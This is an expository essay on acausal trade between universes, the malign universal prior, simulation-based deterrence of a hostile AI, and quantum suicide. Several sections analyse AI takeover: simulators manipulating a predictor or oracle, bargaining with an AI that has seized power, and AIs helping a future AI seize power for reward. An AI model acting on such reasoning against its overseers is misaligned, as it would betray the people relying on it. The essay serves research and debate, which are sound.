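Suppose civilisation A, in universe 1, values widgets, and civilisation B, in universe 2, values diamonds. Universe 1 can make three diamonds with the resources for one widget, and universe 2 can make three widgets with the resources for one diamond. Both civilisations give universe 1 a weight of 0.8 and universe 2 a weight of 0.2. If A gives up 10 widgets to make 30 diamonds, and B gives up 40 diamonds to make 120 widgets, A's score changes by 0.2 × 120 − 0.8 × 10 = 16, and B's by 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 40 = 16.

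In general, let e1 be the number of diamonds that universe 1 can make for each widget given up, and e2 the number of widgets that universe 2 can make for each diamond given up. Both sides can gain if

e1 × e2 × (b1/b2) > a1/a2

If both sides use the same measure, the weights cancel and the condition is e1 × e2 > 1. If each side gives its own universe nine times the weight of the other's, e1 × e2 must exceed 81. A threefold advantage on each side gives a product of only 9, which is far too small.

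The post concludes that if acausal trade works, our universe will end up mostly full of whatever it is comparatively good at producing, rather than what its inhabitants most want. Anthony DiGiovanni, an expert consulted for the post, thought that people who work on acausal trade already accepted this as a baseline. Emery Cooper, also consulted, thought strong specialisation was plausible between universes with different laws of physics, but also expected "compromise goods", which satisfy several sets of values at once, to matter a great deal. A society of complex minds might be one such good.

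Diminishing returns also make trade possible under a shared measure. Suppose each universe has 100 units of resources, which can be used equally well to make either good, and the value of a good in a universe is the square root of the units spent on it there. Both universes have a weight of 0.5. Without trade, A scores 0.5 × √100, or 5. If both civilisations split their resources evenly between the two goods, A has widgets worth √50 in each universe and scores about 7.1, or 41 per cent more. B gains the same amount.

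Treutlein analyses how fast such gains shrink when each side counts its own part of reality more heavily. His example has two types of civilisation. Each gives probability p that any other civilisation is of its own type, and p plays the same role as the weight each side puts on its own universe in the square-root example. His formulas give the following gains over acting alone. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

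| Weight on one's own side | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Armstrong called the pattern in the square-root column a "double decrease". When A gives less weight to B's universe, it values each widget there less and makes fewer diamonds in exchange. B does the same, so the gains fall roughly with the square of the weight given to the other universe. Under logarithmic returns, though, the first few units devoted to a goal are so valuable that a small amount of trade is still worthwhile.

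### One compromise for everyone

Civilisations could each look for partners one at a time, or they could all follow a single compromise. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues for the single compromise, starting with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike about strange problems, each send in a letter choosing to cooperate or defect, without talking to one another. Cooperating gives each of the others $2, while defecting gives the sender $5.

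Whatever the others do, defecting pays a person $5 more. But they get $38 each if they all cooperate and only $5 each if they all defect. Since they think alike, a person who cooperates should expect that more of the others will too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld thinks civilisations in a large enough universe, or in many universes, are in a similar position. His example is someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little remains. She can reduce it a little further, for a gain of 1, or create a flourishing society that people with other values elsewhere would rate at 100. Somewhere else, a lover of art may live in a world full of art and suffering, where one more artwork would add little. If they reason alike, both do better by their own standards when each helps the other's cause.

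The compromise includes every agent whose decision to cooperate is correlated with one's own, as long as one can help it and it cares about other universes. The agent doesn't have to be able to repay the help, since A may help B, B may help C, and C may help A. Oesterheld goes further and says that one should help cooperators who can't help anybody, because one may benefit from agents one can't help.

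Oesterheld argues that cooperators should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. In a symmetrical case where their choices match perfectly, each agent gives its own goals no priority. If an agent can produce b units for its own goals or c units for each of k randomly chosen cooperators, it should help the others whenever k × c is greater than b. When the agents' positions differ, he tentatively proposes setting the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise, but he leaves open how to measure that gain.

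Treutlein turned this into a formal model. For a civilisation of type t, the expected utility of a joint plan is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × sum over types s of p(s | t) × u(s, t)

- n is the number of civilisations.
- p(s | t) is the probability that a civilisation of type t gives to any other one being of type s.
- u(s, t) is the utility that a civilisation of type s produces for the goals of type t.

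The term outside the sum is the utility the civilisation gets from what it does for itself in its own universe. When n is large, nearly all of the civilisation's utility comes from what the others do.

The formula depends on several assumptions. Each civilisation's utility must be a sum of separate contributions from each universe, which excludes any civilisation that cares about average happiness across all of them. There must be finitely many civilisations, although Treutlein thinks a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation is most likely infinite. All civilisations must start from the same prior probabilities over types. He also assumes it makes no difference which universe a civilisation occupies. A caring measure that favours particular universes violates this last assumption, so his model doesn't cover the trade with ratios of 1 and 9.

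Treutlein proves that, under his assumptions, when the range of options is smooth, an outcome can be efficient only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum. Otherwise some mutual gain is still possible. For example, suppose A could make three more diamonds by giving up one widget, while B could make two more widgets by giving up two diamonds. If both did this, there would be one more widget and one more diamond in total.

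Treutlein disagrees with one way of choosing the weights for a compromise, which is to rescale everyone's utilities to have equal variance and then add them up. In his counterexample, one player can accept a loss of 1 to spare another a loss of 3, but the other has nothing to offer in return. The rescaled sum is highest if the first player accepts the loss. He thinks a rational player would refuse to join, since a compromise has to benefit everyone in it.

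The time at which the parties fix the weights also matters. Oesterheld gives an example in which two people will receive cake from a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla. Each can press a button that sends one unit of cake to herself or one that sends 1.2 units to the other. One values strawberry at 2 per unit and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Before they know the flavour, their best agreement is to send all the cake to whoever likes that flavour more. If both flavours are equally likely, each expects a value of 2.2 under this agreement and 1.5 without it.

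Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The strawberry-lover now gets nothing from the agreement, but would get 1 by keeping her own cake. If she updates on the flavour, she will want to withdraw, and since the two think alike, both should have expected this. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should commit to updateless weights before they learn who will benefit.

### Too many partners, too weakly linked

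Real civilisations are not near-copies of one another, so A's choice may be only very weak evidence about B's. Oesterheld replies that weak correlations add up. If an agent's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion others is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the agent should expect ten million more of them to do so.

Weakly correlated decisions can justify trade only if many civilisations share each set of goals. Suppose civilisations A and B have different goals, and a civilisation that helps the other side loses 1 unit of value by its own goals and adds 3 by the other side's. Suppose also that A's decision to help makes every other civilisation 1 percentage point more likely to help. If B is the only other civilisation, A loses 1 unit and expects to gain 0.03. But if a million others share A's goals and a million share B's, A should expect 10,000 more of each kind to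 help. By A's goals, the help from B's kind adds 30,000 units and the help from A's kind takes away 10,000, so the net gain is about 20,000. If the correlation were ten times weaker, the net gain would still be about 2,000.

If there are nearly as many sets of goals as civilisations, the case is more like the one with only B. Treutlein mentions this possibility and leaves it unresolved. On the all-computations view, each of these groups is infinite, so A would have to compare their measures instead of their numbers.

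Oesterheld doubts that A's choice is correlated only with the choices of its near-copies, because agents can use the same decision theory to pursue very different goals. If it were, there would be nothing to trade, since the near-copies would mostly share A's goals. Some correlations might also be negative, so that A's help made others less likely to help. But there can't be many strong negative correlations, because if B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C does the same as A.

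There may also be too few agents willing to trade across universes. A participant in the discussion *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* expected that evolution would not favour such agents. The reply was that we can care about a spaceship after it passes a black hole's event horizon, even though its fate can no longer affect our genes. This example shows that such concerns can arise, but not how common they are.

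If traders are common, some will want diamonds and others will want universes without diamonds. A can't negotiate with each in turn, but it can add up what they all want and follow the total. When cooperators with equal resources disagree about an issue, Oesterheld recommends leaving it alone and spending the effort on something both sides value. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* concluded that one's own values should have very little influence on one's actions, since they are one sample among countless others.

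To compute the total, A needs to know how values are distributed across universes. A critic of *Universes can specialize* objected that finding out would require simulating whole civilisations. Oesterheld suggests drawing on the study of biological and cultural evolution, but expects the result to be vague. More data would not settle what the distribution is, because its weights depend on the reference machine.

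### Agreeing on terms

In the trade with ratios of 1 and 9, A prefers a ratio of widgets to diamonds near 9 and B prefers one near 1. They can't haggle, and they don't share a measure by which to call a division equal. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, requires no shared measure. It picks the terms that maximise the product of the two sides' gains:

(a2 × y − a1 × x) × (b1 × x − b2 × y)

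Suppose each universe has 100 units of resources. The product is highest when B spends all 100 units on widgets and A spends about 56 on diamonds, a ratio of 1.8. A's score rises from 50 to about 72, and B's from 10 to 50. If A multiplied all its scores by ten, the product would be ten times as large but the best terms would be the same, so it doesn't matter that A's and B's scores are not comparable.

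Both sides still have to choose this solution independently. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given what that action implies about the others' actions. He proves that any plan that leaves nobody worse off than acting alone is such an equilibrium. Rational agents could therefore settle on many different terms, or fail to choose the same ones.

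He argues that the Nash solution is simple and follows from plausible axioms, so other civilisations would probably find it too. As evidence, he mentions that Google Scholar returns over ten times as many papers for it as for its main rival, though he grants that this may be because Nash is famous or because his solution was published first. The count is also weak evidence about civilisations in other universes, since it reflects the solution's popularity among economists on Earth.

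A and B also need to know each other's weights. If A thinks B's ratio is 9 when it is 1.5, A will expect a trade at 1.8 that B would refuse. Treutlein says that without a common prior, the gains could shrink further or the analysis could break down completely.

Some civilisations may gain more from a deal that excludes others. For example, two out of three may do better alone if the third contributes little. Treutlein shows that this can make the Nash bargaining solution unstable. In his model, a compromise that no group has reason to leave is guaranteed to exist only if each group expects the outsiders to respond to its departure with whichever of their efficient plans is worst for the group.

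### Threats

The Nash solution measures each side's gains relative to the outcome without a deal, which gives each side a reason to make that outcome worse for the other. Suppose A and B can divide 20 units of benefit however they like, and each gets 0 without a deal. The solution gives them 10 each. Now suppose that without a deal A would damage something B values in universe 1, at a loss of 1 to A and 10 to B. The solution then gives A 14.5 and B 5.5, which equalises their gains from this new starting point. If B would lose 30 from the damage instead, A gets 24.5 and B gets −4.5, so B would have been better off if neither side had considered trading.

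Treutlein confirms that bargaining from threats can leave someone worse off than if everyone acted alone. He argues that coercion should not matter in cooperation based on similarity, because nobody makes an explicit threat. But he notes that nobody explicitly bargains either, and he still uses bargaining theory, so threats might be relevant for the same reason. *Universes can specialize* suggests that cooperators should coordinate to make coercion unprofitable, and includes this among the deals that people might make before they know their position.

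B's exposure to A's threats depends on the measure B uses to weight universes. If B gives universe 1 no weight, A can't use what happens there to threaten B or to offer it anything. An agent could also threaten or reward B by simulating it, which raises separate questions.

### The argument from larger universes

A total utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and so wants civilisation to use the resources of distant galaxies to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom called the loss of those lives "astronomical waste". Dai has argued that someone who believes in other universes may have to consider more than this waste, because some universes could support far more lives than ours.

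He began with an imaginary trade in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). It uses the moral parliament, a model by Bostrom and Toby Ord in which someone unsure about ethics gives each moral theory a number of delegates, who vote on what she should do. Suppose utilitarian delegates and their rivals each have half the votes. The person doesn't know whether she is in a small universe that can support one unit of good lives or a large one that can support a million. The rivals care equally about decisions in both universes.

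If the two universes have equal weight, the utilitarians should give up all their votes in the small universe for one more percentage point of the votes in the large one. They lose half a unit in one universe and gain 10,000 in the other. The rivals also benefit, because they gain 50 percentage points in the small universe and lose one in the large one. If the person then finds that her universe is small and acts as though the delegates had made this deal, she will ignore astronomical waste.

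The result depends on the weights. If the large universe has a billionth of the small one's weight, a vote there is worth only a thousandth as much to the utilitarians as a vote in the small universe. The utilitarians should then give up at most a thousandth of their votes in the small universe, even in exchange for all their rivals' votes in the large one. The person would still care about astronomical waste almost as much as before.

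In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai acknowledged that a utilitarian may not accept a deal that nobody made, and gave an argument that doesn't rely on such a deal. If every mathematical structure exists, many universes with far more resources than ours contain simulations of us or other computations whose results depend on what we choose. Some universes may contain devices that answer questions no ordinary computer can, and some of those answers may depend on our decisions. Superintelligent beings elsewhere may also reason about our choices without simulating us step by step. Our decisions would then affect what happens in those universes, where much more may be at stake.

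Whether more is at stake in a larger universe depends on how the measure treats size. Suppose the larger universe supports 10⁹⁰ times as many lives as ours, takes 10⁹⁰ times as many steps to compute, and needs a program 100 bits longer. The extra bits divide its weight by about 10³⁰.

| How the agent weighs lives | Importance of the larger universe compared with ours |
|---|---|
| Universal distribution, with every life given its universe's full weight | About 10⁶⁰ times as great |
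| Simplified speed prior, with every life given its universe's full weight | About 10³⁰ times smaller |
| Universal distribution, with each universe's weight divided among its lives | About 10³⁰ times smaller |

Dai's conclusion follows on the top row. The speed prior reverses it because each additional life takes more steps, and the resulting loss of weight cancels the gain in numbers. Dividing the weight among the lives has a similar effect, because a universe's importance then depends on how well its lives go on average, not on how many there are.

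The top row has its own problem, which is that no universe is large enough to matter most to someone who values every additional life equally. Dai's example of a large universe can support 3^^^3 lives, a number that would be written as a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. A very short program can specify this number, so the universal distribution hardly penalises such a universe for its size. But slightly longer programs can specify far larger numbers, so the total value has no limit.

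Dai considers whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the price. He isn't sure, but thinks the analogy is too loose for the argument to fail for the same reason. He doesn't recommend trying to influence larger universes yet, but wants our descendants to be able to work out whether they should. He warns that they could waste an enormous amount of value by miscalculating what such an attempt is worth. He therefore wants advanced AI to be good enough at philosophy to correct its users' mistakes instead of just deferring to them.

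## Simulators who try to influence a decision

Civilisations in separate universes could also influence each other's decisions by running simulations. Simulators can try to change a prediction that a decision depends on. If the decision-maker has goals of its own, they can simulate it and offer it a reward or threaten it with a penalty.

### Changing a prediction from another universe

The first version comes from a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts his argument that the universal distribution may be "malign". Suppose we build a predictor that uses this distribution and feed it the readings of one camera. It keeps every program that has reproduced the readings so far. One of these programs simulates our laws of physics and outputs the readings of the camera at a specified location. Another simulates a much simpler universe,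 in which intelligent life evolves, and outputs whatever its inhabitants write in a particular place.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why such inhabitants might control what the program outputs. A program has to specify how to run a universe and where in it to read the output. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, it might read one cell at regular intervals. Agents with almost any goals benefit from more control over their surroundings, so in time they may control that cell. They could then simulate our universe and write our camera's readings to the cell correctly for years. When we asked the predictor about an important decision, they would write the answer that suited them.

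The predictor's response depends on how long the two programs are. The following numbers are invented.

| What the program specifies | Our physics and a location | A simple universe and its writers |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 150 bits |
| Where to read | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Which predictor the writers are targeting | – | 480 bits |
| **Total** | **700 bits** | **680 bits** |

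The last 480 bits are necessary because the writers can't put every predictor's data in the same place. Their program is still 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times as much weight as the other. If the two programs predict different values for the next reading, the predictor is more than 99.9999 per cent confident in the writers' answer.

The writers may save bits because they target only predictions that matter. The physics program has to pick out one camera from everything in our universe, including the vast majority that nobody is trying to predict. It could narrow the search to important predictions, but it would have to define importance in very few bits. The writers can work out which predictions are important without making their program any longer.

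Small changes reverse the result:

- If the writers' program needs 25 more bits to pick out our predictor, it has 705 bits. The physics program is then 32 times as heavy, and the writers' answer gets a probability of about 3 per cent.
- On another universal machine, our laws might take 370 bits. If the other lengths stay the same, the physics program is 1,024 times as heavy.
- If the writers' program takes a billion (2³⁰) times as many steps, the simplified speed prior also makes the physics program 1,024 times as heavy.

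The penalty on running time doesn't always help us. If the writers could work out the camera's readings without simulating most of our history, their program might even be the faster one.

### Could the writers do it?

The writers can't see which place in their universe the program reads. If they had to guess among a million equally likely places, they would lose their 20-bit advantage. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they consider the ways their Turing machine might produce its output and look for those they can easily influence. Many are already out of their control, for instance because the machine outputs a great many bits before they can act. They also run historical simulations to learn which civilisations build such predictors, and how those civilisations define the distribution and connect it to their sensors. This makes their guesses better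 than random, but it doesn't show that they would lose fewer than 20 bits by guessing.

Another objection concerns computing power. According to a comment on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the argument requires that understanding the universal distribution well enough to control it take less computing power than using it. The commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. For example, one can work out that the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion have an even sum without adding them up. But that sum has a known shortcut, and nobody has shown that the simulators would find one for their problem.

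The writers can also mislead us only a limited number of times. When they write a false reading and we then see the true one, the predictor eliminates their program. If the physics program is 700 bits long, all the rival programs together can cause at most 700 mistakes. The writers would therefore save their false answers for the decisions they cared about most, such as a decision about a war, where one false answer might be enough.

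*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a universe called Predictoria, where an agent relies on the universal distribution, and a simple universe called Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence that agent. The writer, a former sceptic, now gives the argument some credence but still has many reservations.

### An oracle that asks where it is

David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on the universal distribution. He imagines people who must either go to war with their alien neighbours or accept unjust demands. They ask an honest oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. All the ordinary evidence favours war.

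The oracle reasons that a distant civilisation could, with few resources, run a huge number of short simulations of an oracle facing this question. If that civilisation's values were closer to the aliens', it could show the simulated oracles an approving president only when they had favoured surrender. Suppose there are 999,999 such simulations and one real oracle, all weighted equally. The oracle is then 99.9999 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender. If the simulations exist, this forecast may be accurate for most of these oracles, but the people who asked are not in a simulation and lose territory because of the forecast.

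Matolcsi thinks their mistake was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value. If the right choice is worth a million units in the real universe and nothing in a simulation that contains only an oracle, the simulations add nothing to the comparison, however many there are. He applies this rule to his own bets. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a short simulation, which might end with a message of thanks in the sky. He still wouldn't have bet $100 on seeing the message, because money would be worthless to him if the simulation was about to end.

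In Christiano's version, one simulation may be enough, because a simulation in a place with a short description can have as much weight as a million that are harder to locate. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested using the same principle in our defence by making many copies of our predictor. A million copies with identical readings would give the physics program a million places to read, which would cancel the writers' 20-bit advantage. But the writers could respond by writing the same data in more places.

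### Rewards for an AI that spares humanity

In the second version, the simulators offer the decision-maker a reward or threaten it with a penalty. The usual example is an AI with goals that conflict with ours. Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that people could deter such an AI by making it suspect it was in a simulation.

In Nelson's example, a coin toss decides which of two people will build an AI. One would build a friendly AI, and the other would build a dangerous one by mistake. The first promises that, if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate the dangerous one and shut it off unless it lets people live. The dangerous AI sees the same things whether it is in the real world or the simulation. Nelson gives it a payoff of 0.999 for letting people live. If it refuses, it gets 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation, so it should let them live if the simulation has a probability above 0.001.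 If the AI uses the universal distribution, it lets people live as long as the program that locates it in the simulation is at most nine bits longer than the one that locates it in the real world. If the program is ten bits longer, the simulation's probability falls to 1/1,025 and the AI refuses.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should simulate many societies in which an AI has just seized power. The simulators give a simulated AI ten planets in their own universe if it leaves the people on Earth alone and changes its code so that it will never harm them. The AI must do this before it becomes smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. A real AI that follows the same policy gives up one planet, Earth.

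For an updateless AI that values planets equally in every universe, cooperating is worthwhile if

weight of the simulators' universe × reward > weight of the AI's own universe × cost

| Weight of simulators' universe | Weight of AI's own universe | Reward | Cost | Weighted reward and cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 planets | 1 planet | 2 and 0.8 | Spare Earth |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10 planets | 1 planet | 0.5 and 0.95 | Refuse |
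| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 planets | 1 planet | 1 and 0.95 | Spare Earth |

The last row shows why Matolcsi wants the simulators to pay more if their own success was unlikely. Ten planets is only his example.

The AI may also lose more than one planet by keeping Earth habitable. Doing so may delay its first spacecraft, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even if alien civilisations were expanding towards us. If the simulators gave the AI one ten-millionth, the reward would again be ten times the loss.

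The simulators also have to keep their promise. By the time humanity can deliver the reward, it has survived and has nothing to gain in its own universe by doing so, like someone whom Omega asks for $100. One commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. Another commenter expected an AI unsure whether it would get the reward to put the chance of receiving it at one half. The expected reward is then five planets, and the AI should cooperate only if the simulators' universe has more than a fifth of the weight of its own.

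### How many simulations?

The number of simulations doesn't appear in the updateless condition. Suppose the simulators' universe has a weight of 0.001, the AI's own universe has a weight of 0.999, and the simulators will give 100 planets in total if the AI gives up one planet in its own universe. The weighted reward is 0.1 and the weighted loss is 0.999, so the AI should refuse. Running more simulations helps the simulators only if they also give more planets in total. If they split the same 100 planets among a million simulations, each AI gets a ten-thousandth of a planet and the weighted reward is still 0.1.

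The number of simulations can determine what an AI does if it reasons from where it probably is, especially if it cares only about its own survival. Keeping a simulated AI running takes few resources, so the simulators can promise survival to every one that cooperates and shut off the rest. Suppose that in the real world, cooperating lowers the AI's chance of survival by one percentage point.

| Simulations | Probability of being in one | Expected gain in survival from cooperating | Expected loss | Choice |
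|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Refuse |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | Cooperate |

An AI that wants planets should still refuse after calculating the same 0.999, because it expects only a ten-thousandth of a planet for itself. If it counted all 100 planets as its own, it would make the same mistake as the copied prisoner who multiplies his confidence by the full value of a shared prize. An updateless AI could also respond to the number of simulations if it valued each copy's survival separately, as the prisoner could value separate hours of music.

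Another problem with relying on the number of simulations is that both sides can run them. A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal pointed out that an AI that had won could simulate its younger self and reward the copies that had taken everything. If humans win in 1 per cent of the measure and run a million simulations, the AI needs only about 10,000 in the other 99 per cent to match them. Matolcsi answered that simulations take few resources compared with the rewards, and that he expected humans to offer more in rewards than the AI. On this view, the total reward offered is again decisive.

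He conceded that the number of simulations doesn't matter "among optimal agents", and that an AI maximising expected utility would be indifferent between a million payments of ten planets and one payment of ten million planets. He would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to seize power may not reason this way and he would lose almost nothing by dividing the payment.

### How much weight do the survivors have?

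The AI researcher Nate Soares had argued that decision theory will not save us from a hostile AI. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he dismissed the simulations as a distraction and asked whether the universes in which humanity survives have enough weight to compensate the AI.

He warned against treating a probability of survival as the weight of the quantum branches in which humanity survives. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may not know whether survival is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If survival would have required 75 coin tosses to land differently, the surviving branches have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the others. Suppose the survivors control 10²² stars and give the AI all of them. The weighted reward is then about a quarter of a star, which is too little to get even one star in exchange.

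The 20 per cent may be enough for an AI that hasn't yet worked out which case it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the surviving branches have almost all the weight, and an 80 per cent chance that they have almost none. Their expected weight is 0.2, so it should accept ten planets for one. If it first investigates and finds that they have almost none, it should refuse. Matolcsi requires the AI to commit early so that it can't check whether it is in a simulation, but an early commitment would help here too.

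Matolcsi also thought 2⁻⁷⁵ was far too low, because humanity's chances should be measured from an earlier point. Over 50 years, small quantum events can change which people are born. Matolcsi argued that if all those events together could barely change the odds, one person's work could barely change them either, and Soares would do better to buy bed nets against malaria. Soares replied that he didn't know which way the outcome was settled, and that he acted for the sake of worlds where his choices mattered. He agreed that going back several decades would greatly increase the surviving share, but said that survivors from such distant branches would have many more lost populations to save.

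Matolcsi answered that only the ratio of survivors to failures matters. If that ratio is one to a billion, the survivors must give up more than a billion planets for each one spared, which is still a tiny fraction of 10²² stars. The two men's conclusions therefore depend mostly on how quickly the weight of success falls, which neither can measure.

Soares had also argued that the survivors couldn't tell which of the many possible AIs had destroyed the others. He withdrew this argument after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they discussed its terms. The survivors could watch their own region of space for civilisations about to build a hostile AI, and use those cases as a sample. Soares added that in such cases the survivors could skip the simulation and openly buy the local people from the AI.

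Soares's remaining objection is that other traders may want the same planet. Suppose the survivors' offer has a weighted value of 2 to the AI, while an AI in another universe offers something worth 2.5 for turning Earth into staples. The first AI would rather spare Earth than get nothing for it, but it would gain more by making the staples. Aliens might also trade to have copies of Earth's people preserved, and Soares expected the fate of those copies to be more likely strange than pleasant.

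### Threats, and agents that ignore simulators

The same condition seems to apply to threats, with a penalty in place of the reward, if the simulators will make the threat whatever the AI's policy is. If their universe has a weight of 0.2 and the penalty is a loss of ten planets, the AI loses 2 by refusing and 0.8 by complying. But simulators who expect a refusal gain nothing by threatening, and may not bother. If only a fraction q of them would punish the AI anyway, refusing costs 2 × q, so the AI should refuse if q is less than 0.4. Soares took it for granted that sane agents ignore threats of this kind.

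Matolcsi also rejects threats, mainly on moral grounds. He wants every simulated AI to be better off than if nobody had created it, so normally even those that refuse get a server to run on. Soares still counted the plan as a threat to an AI that weighs its experiences by the number of its instances. They disagree about what to compare the offer with. The offer is generous compared with never existing, but an AI that expected to take over the real world may see the simulations as a way to make refusal more dangerous.

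One proposed safeguard is to build agents that ignore simulators completely. One commenter on Matolcsi's oracle post suggested designing the oracle to care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in the real universe, so that its performance in simulations would not matter. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* treated the problem as one of decision theory and said that the agent can simply refuse to do what the simulators want. Another commenter on the oracle post thought that the simulators' unknown wishes would cancel out. Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that nearly all simulators would benefit if we handed power to an AI that worked out what they valued and served those values.

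An AI that ignores simulators would give up a weighted gain of 1.2 planets in the first row of the table of rewards. Matolcsi would rather have agents that can accept fair deals, but they would need a reliable way to distinguish an offer from a threat. An agent that assumes it is never in a simulation will also make false predictions whenever it is in one. Nelson listed this built-in assumption among the things that could make a dangerous AI impossible to deter. Builders who use it to protect their AI from hostile simulators would therefore also prevent anyone from using a simulation to restrain that AI.

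More recent work considers AIs that choose actions for the reward they expect. Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives* (2026) discusses "anthropic capture", in which people or AIs commit to simulating such a system to influence it. Developers could also promise the system that a future superintelligence will judge the system's actions and reward it later. This might encourage good behaviour, but would also give the system a reason to try to shape that superintelligence's goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) speculates that some AIs might help a future AI seize power because they expect it to reward them afterwards.

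## The quantum suicide gamble

An AI that cares only about staying alive may answer the simulators differently from one that wants planets. A similar difference in values divides people over quantum suicide, a thought experiment about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A quantum event has two equally weighted results. One leaves a woman unharmed, and the other kills her before she can notice anything. If many-worlds is true, both results occur, each in its own branch. Since nobody experiences being dead, some people conclude that she should expect to experience only survival. (The further claim that she should expect to survive indefinitely needs more assumptions.)

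Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, credits the thought experiment to Hans Moravec, Marchal and Euan Squires, and its popularity to Tegmark. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, proposed it as the only experiment he could think of that might use existing technology to distinguish many-worlds from its main rivals. He claimed that the woman would certainly perceive her own survival, but that her assistant would see her die in almost all the final branches. After ten rounds, she is alive in branches that carry 1/1,024 of the original weight.

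No position in this debate gives anyone a sound reason to risk their life. Turchin takes the idea more seriously than most writers, but he begins with a disclaimer that it is not an argument for suicide, and he urges any reader considering suicide to seek professional help. The thought experiment interests philosophers because two ways of adding up branches, which normally agree, lead to opposite conclusions about whether to take the gamble.

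### All the branches, or only the survivors

Suppose the woman values her life at 10 and death at 0. Somebody offers her a gamble in which she receives a prize worth 1 in half of the branches, by weight, and dies in the other half.

| Rule | Score for accepting | Score for refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every branch | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| Average over the branches she survives | (0.5 × 11) ÷ 0.5 = 11 | 10 | Accept |

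If she survives in every branch, the two rules give the same score, because the surviving branches have all the weight. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, attributes the confusion to this agreement in everyday cases, because people get used to treating a branch's weight and its probability as the same number and don't notice that they differ when somebody dies.

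The second rule also ignores the size of the risk. If the woman survives in a share s of the weight, the first rule scores the gamble at 11 × s, so she should accept only if s is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The second rule scores it at 11 whatever s is. It would recommend the gamble even if she survived in only a millionth of the weight and the prize were one penny.

The second rule gets 11 by discarding the branches where she dies and rescaling the weights of the rest to sum to one. The updating agent discarded the blue-sky universe in the same way, but only after seeing a red sky. The woman has not yet seen anything, so an ordinary updating agent in her position would still give the fatal branches half the weight and would refuse the gamble.

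In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), the philosopher David Papineau calls the mistake "premature renormalization". A survivor can be certain afterwards that she survived, but it doesn't follow that she should have been certain beforehand, when half the weight still led to her death. An updateless agent never discards branches, before or after the event, so it scores the gamble at 5.5.

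### An updateless agent that accepts

Omitting the update doesn't guarantee a refusal. UDT's utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so a designer could define it as the average value of the woman's life across the branches in which she is alive at the end. An agent with this utility function keeps every branch and every weight, but still scores the gamble at 11. The designer has moved the discarding of branches from the decision theory into the agent's values. This supports the reader who thought that quantum immortality didn't belong on Dai's list of problems that motivated UDT.

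Those values have strange consequences. Suppose the woman receives the offer in only half of her branches. Her choice has no effect on the other half, but it can depend on how well she is doing there:

| Value of her life in the other half | Average if she accepts | Average if she refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.25 × 11 + 0.5 × 10) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.3 | 10 | Accept |
| 1 | (0.25 × 11 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 4.3 | 5.5 | Refuse |

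With a weighted sum, the other half cancels out, and refusing is better by 2.25 in both rows.

An average can also rise without anyone being better off. Finney had written about increasing the fraction of one's near-copies who have good experiences. In *Measure again*, Mallah (1999) told him that he was confusing this fraction with the total, "unnormalized" measure. Removing the people with worse experiences raises the fraction, but it doesn't make the people with good experiences more numerous or happier.

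### Levy's life insurance

The woman's choice can also depend on whether she cares about anyone besides herself. In a reply to Dai's message about the bet across two universes, George Levy considered someone who cares only about her own existence and calculates everything on the assumption that she survives. Levy wrote that, for her, the gamble and a life of leisure are justified, and working overtime is not. If she also considers her family, she should buy life insurance and work overtime to pay for it.

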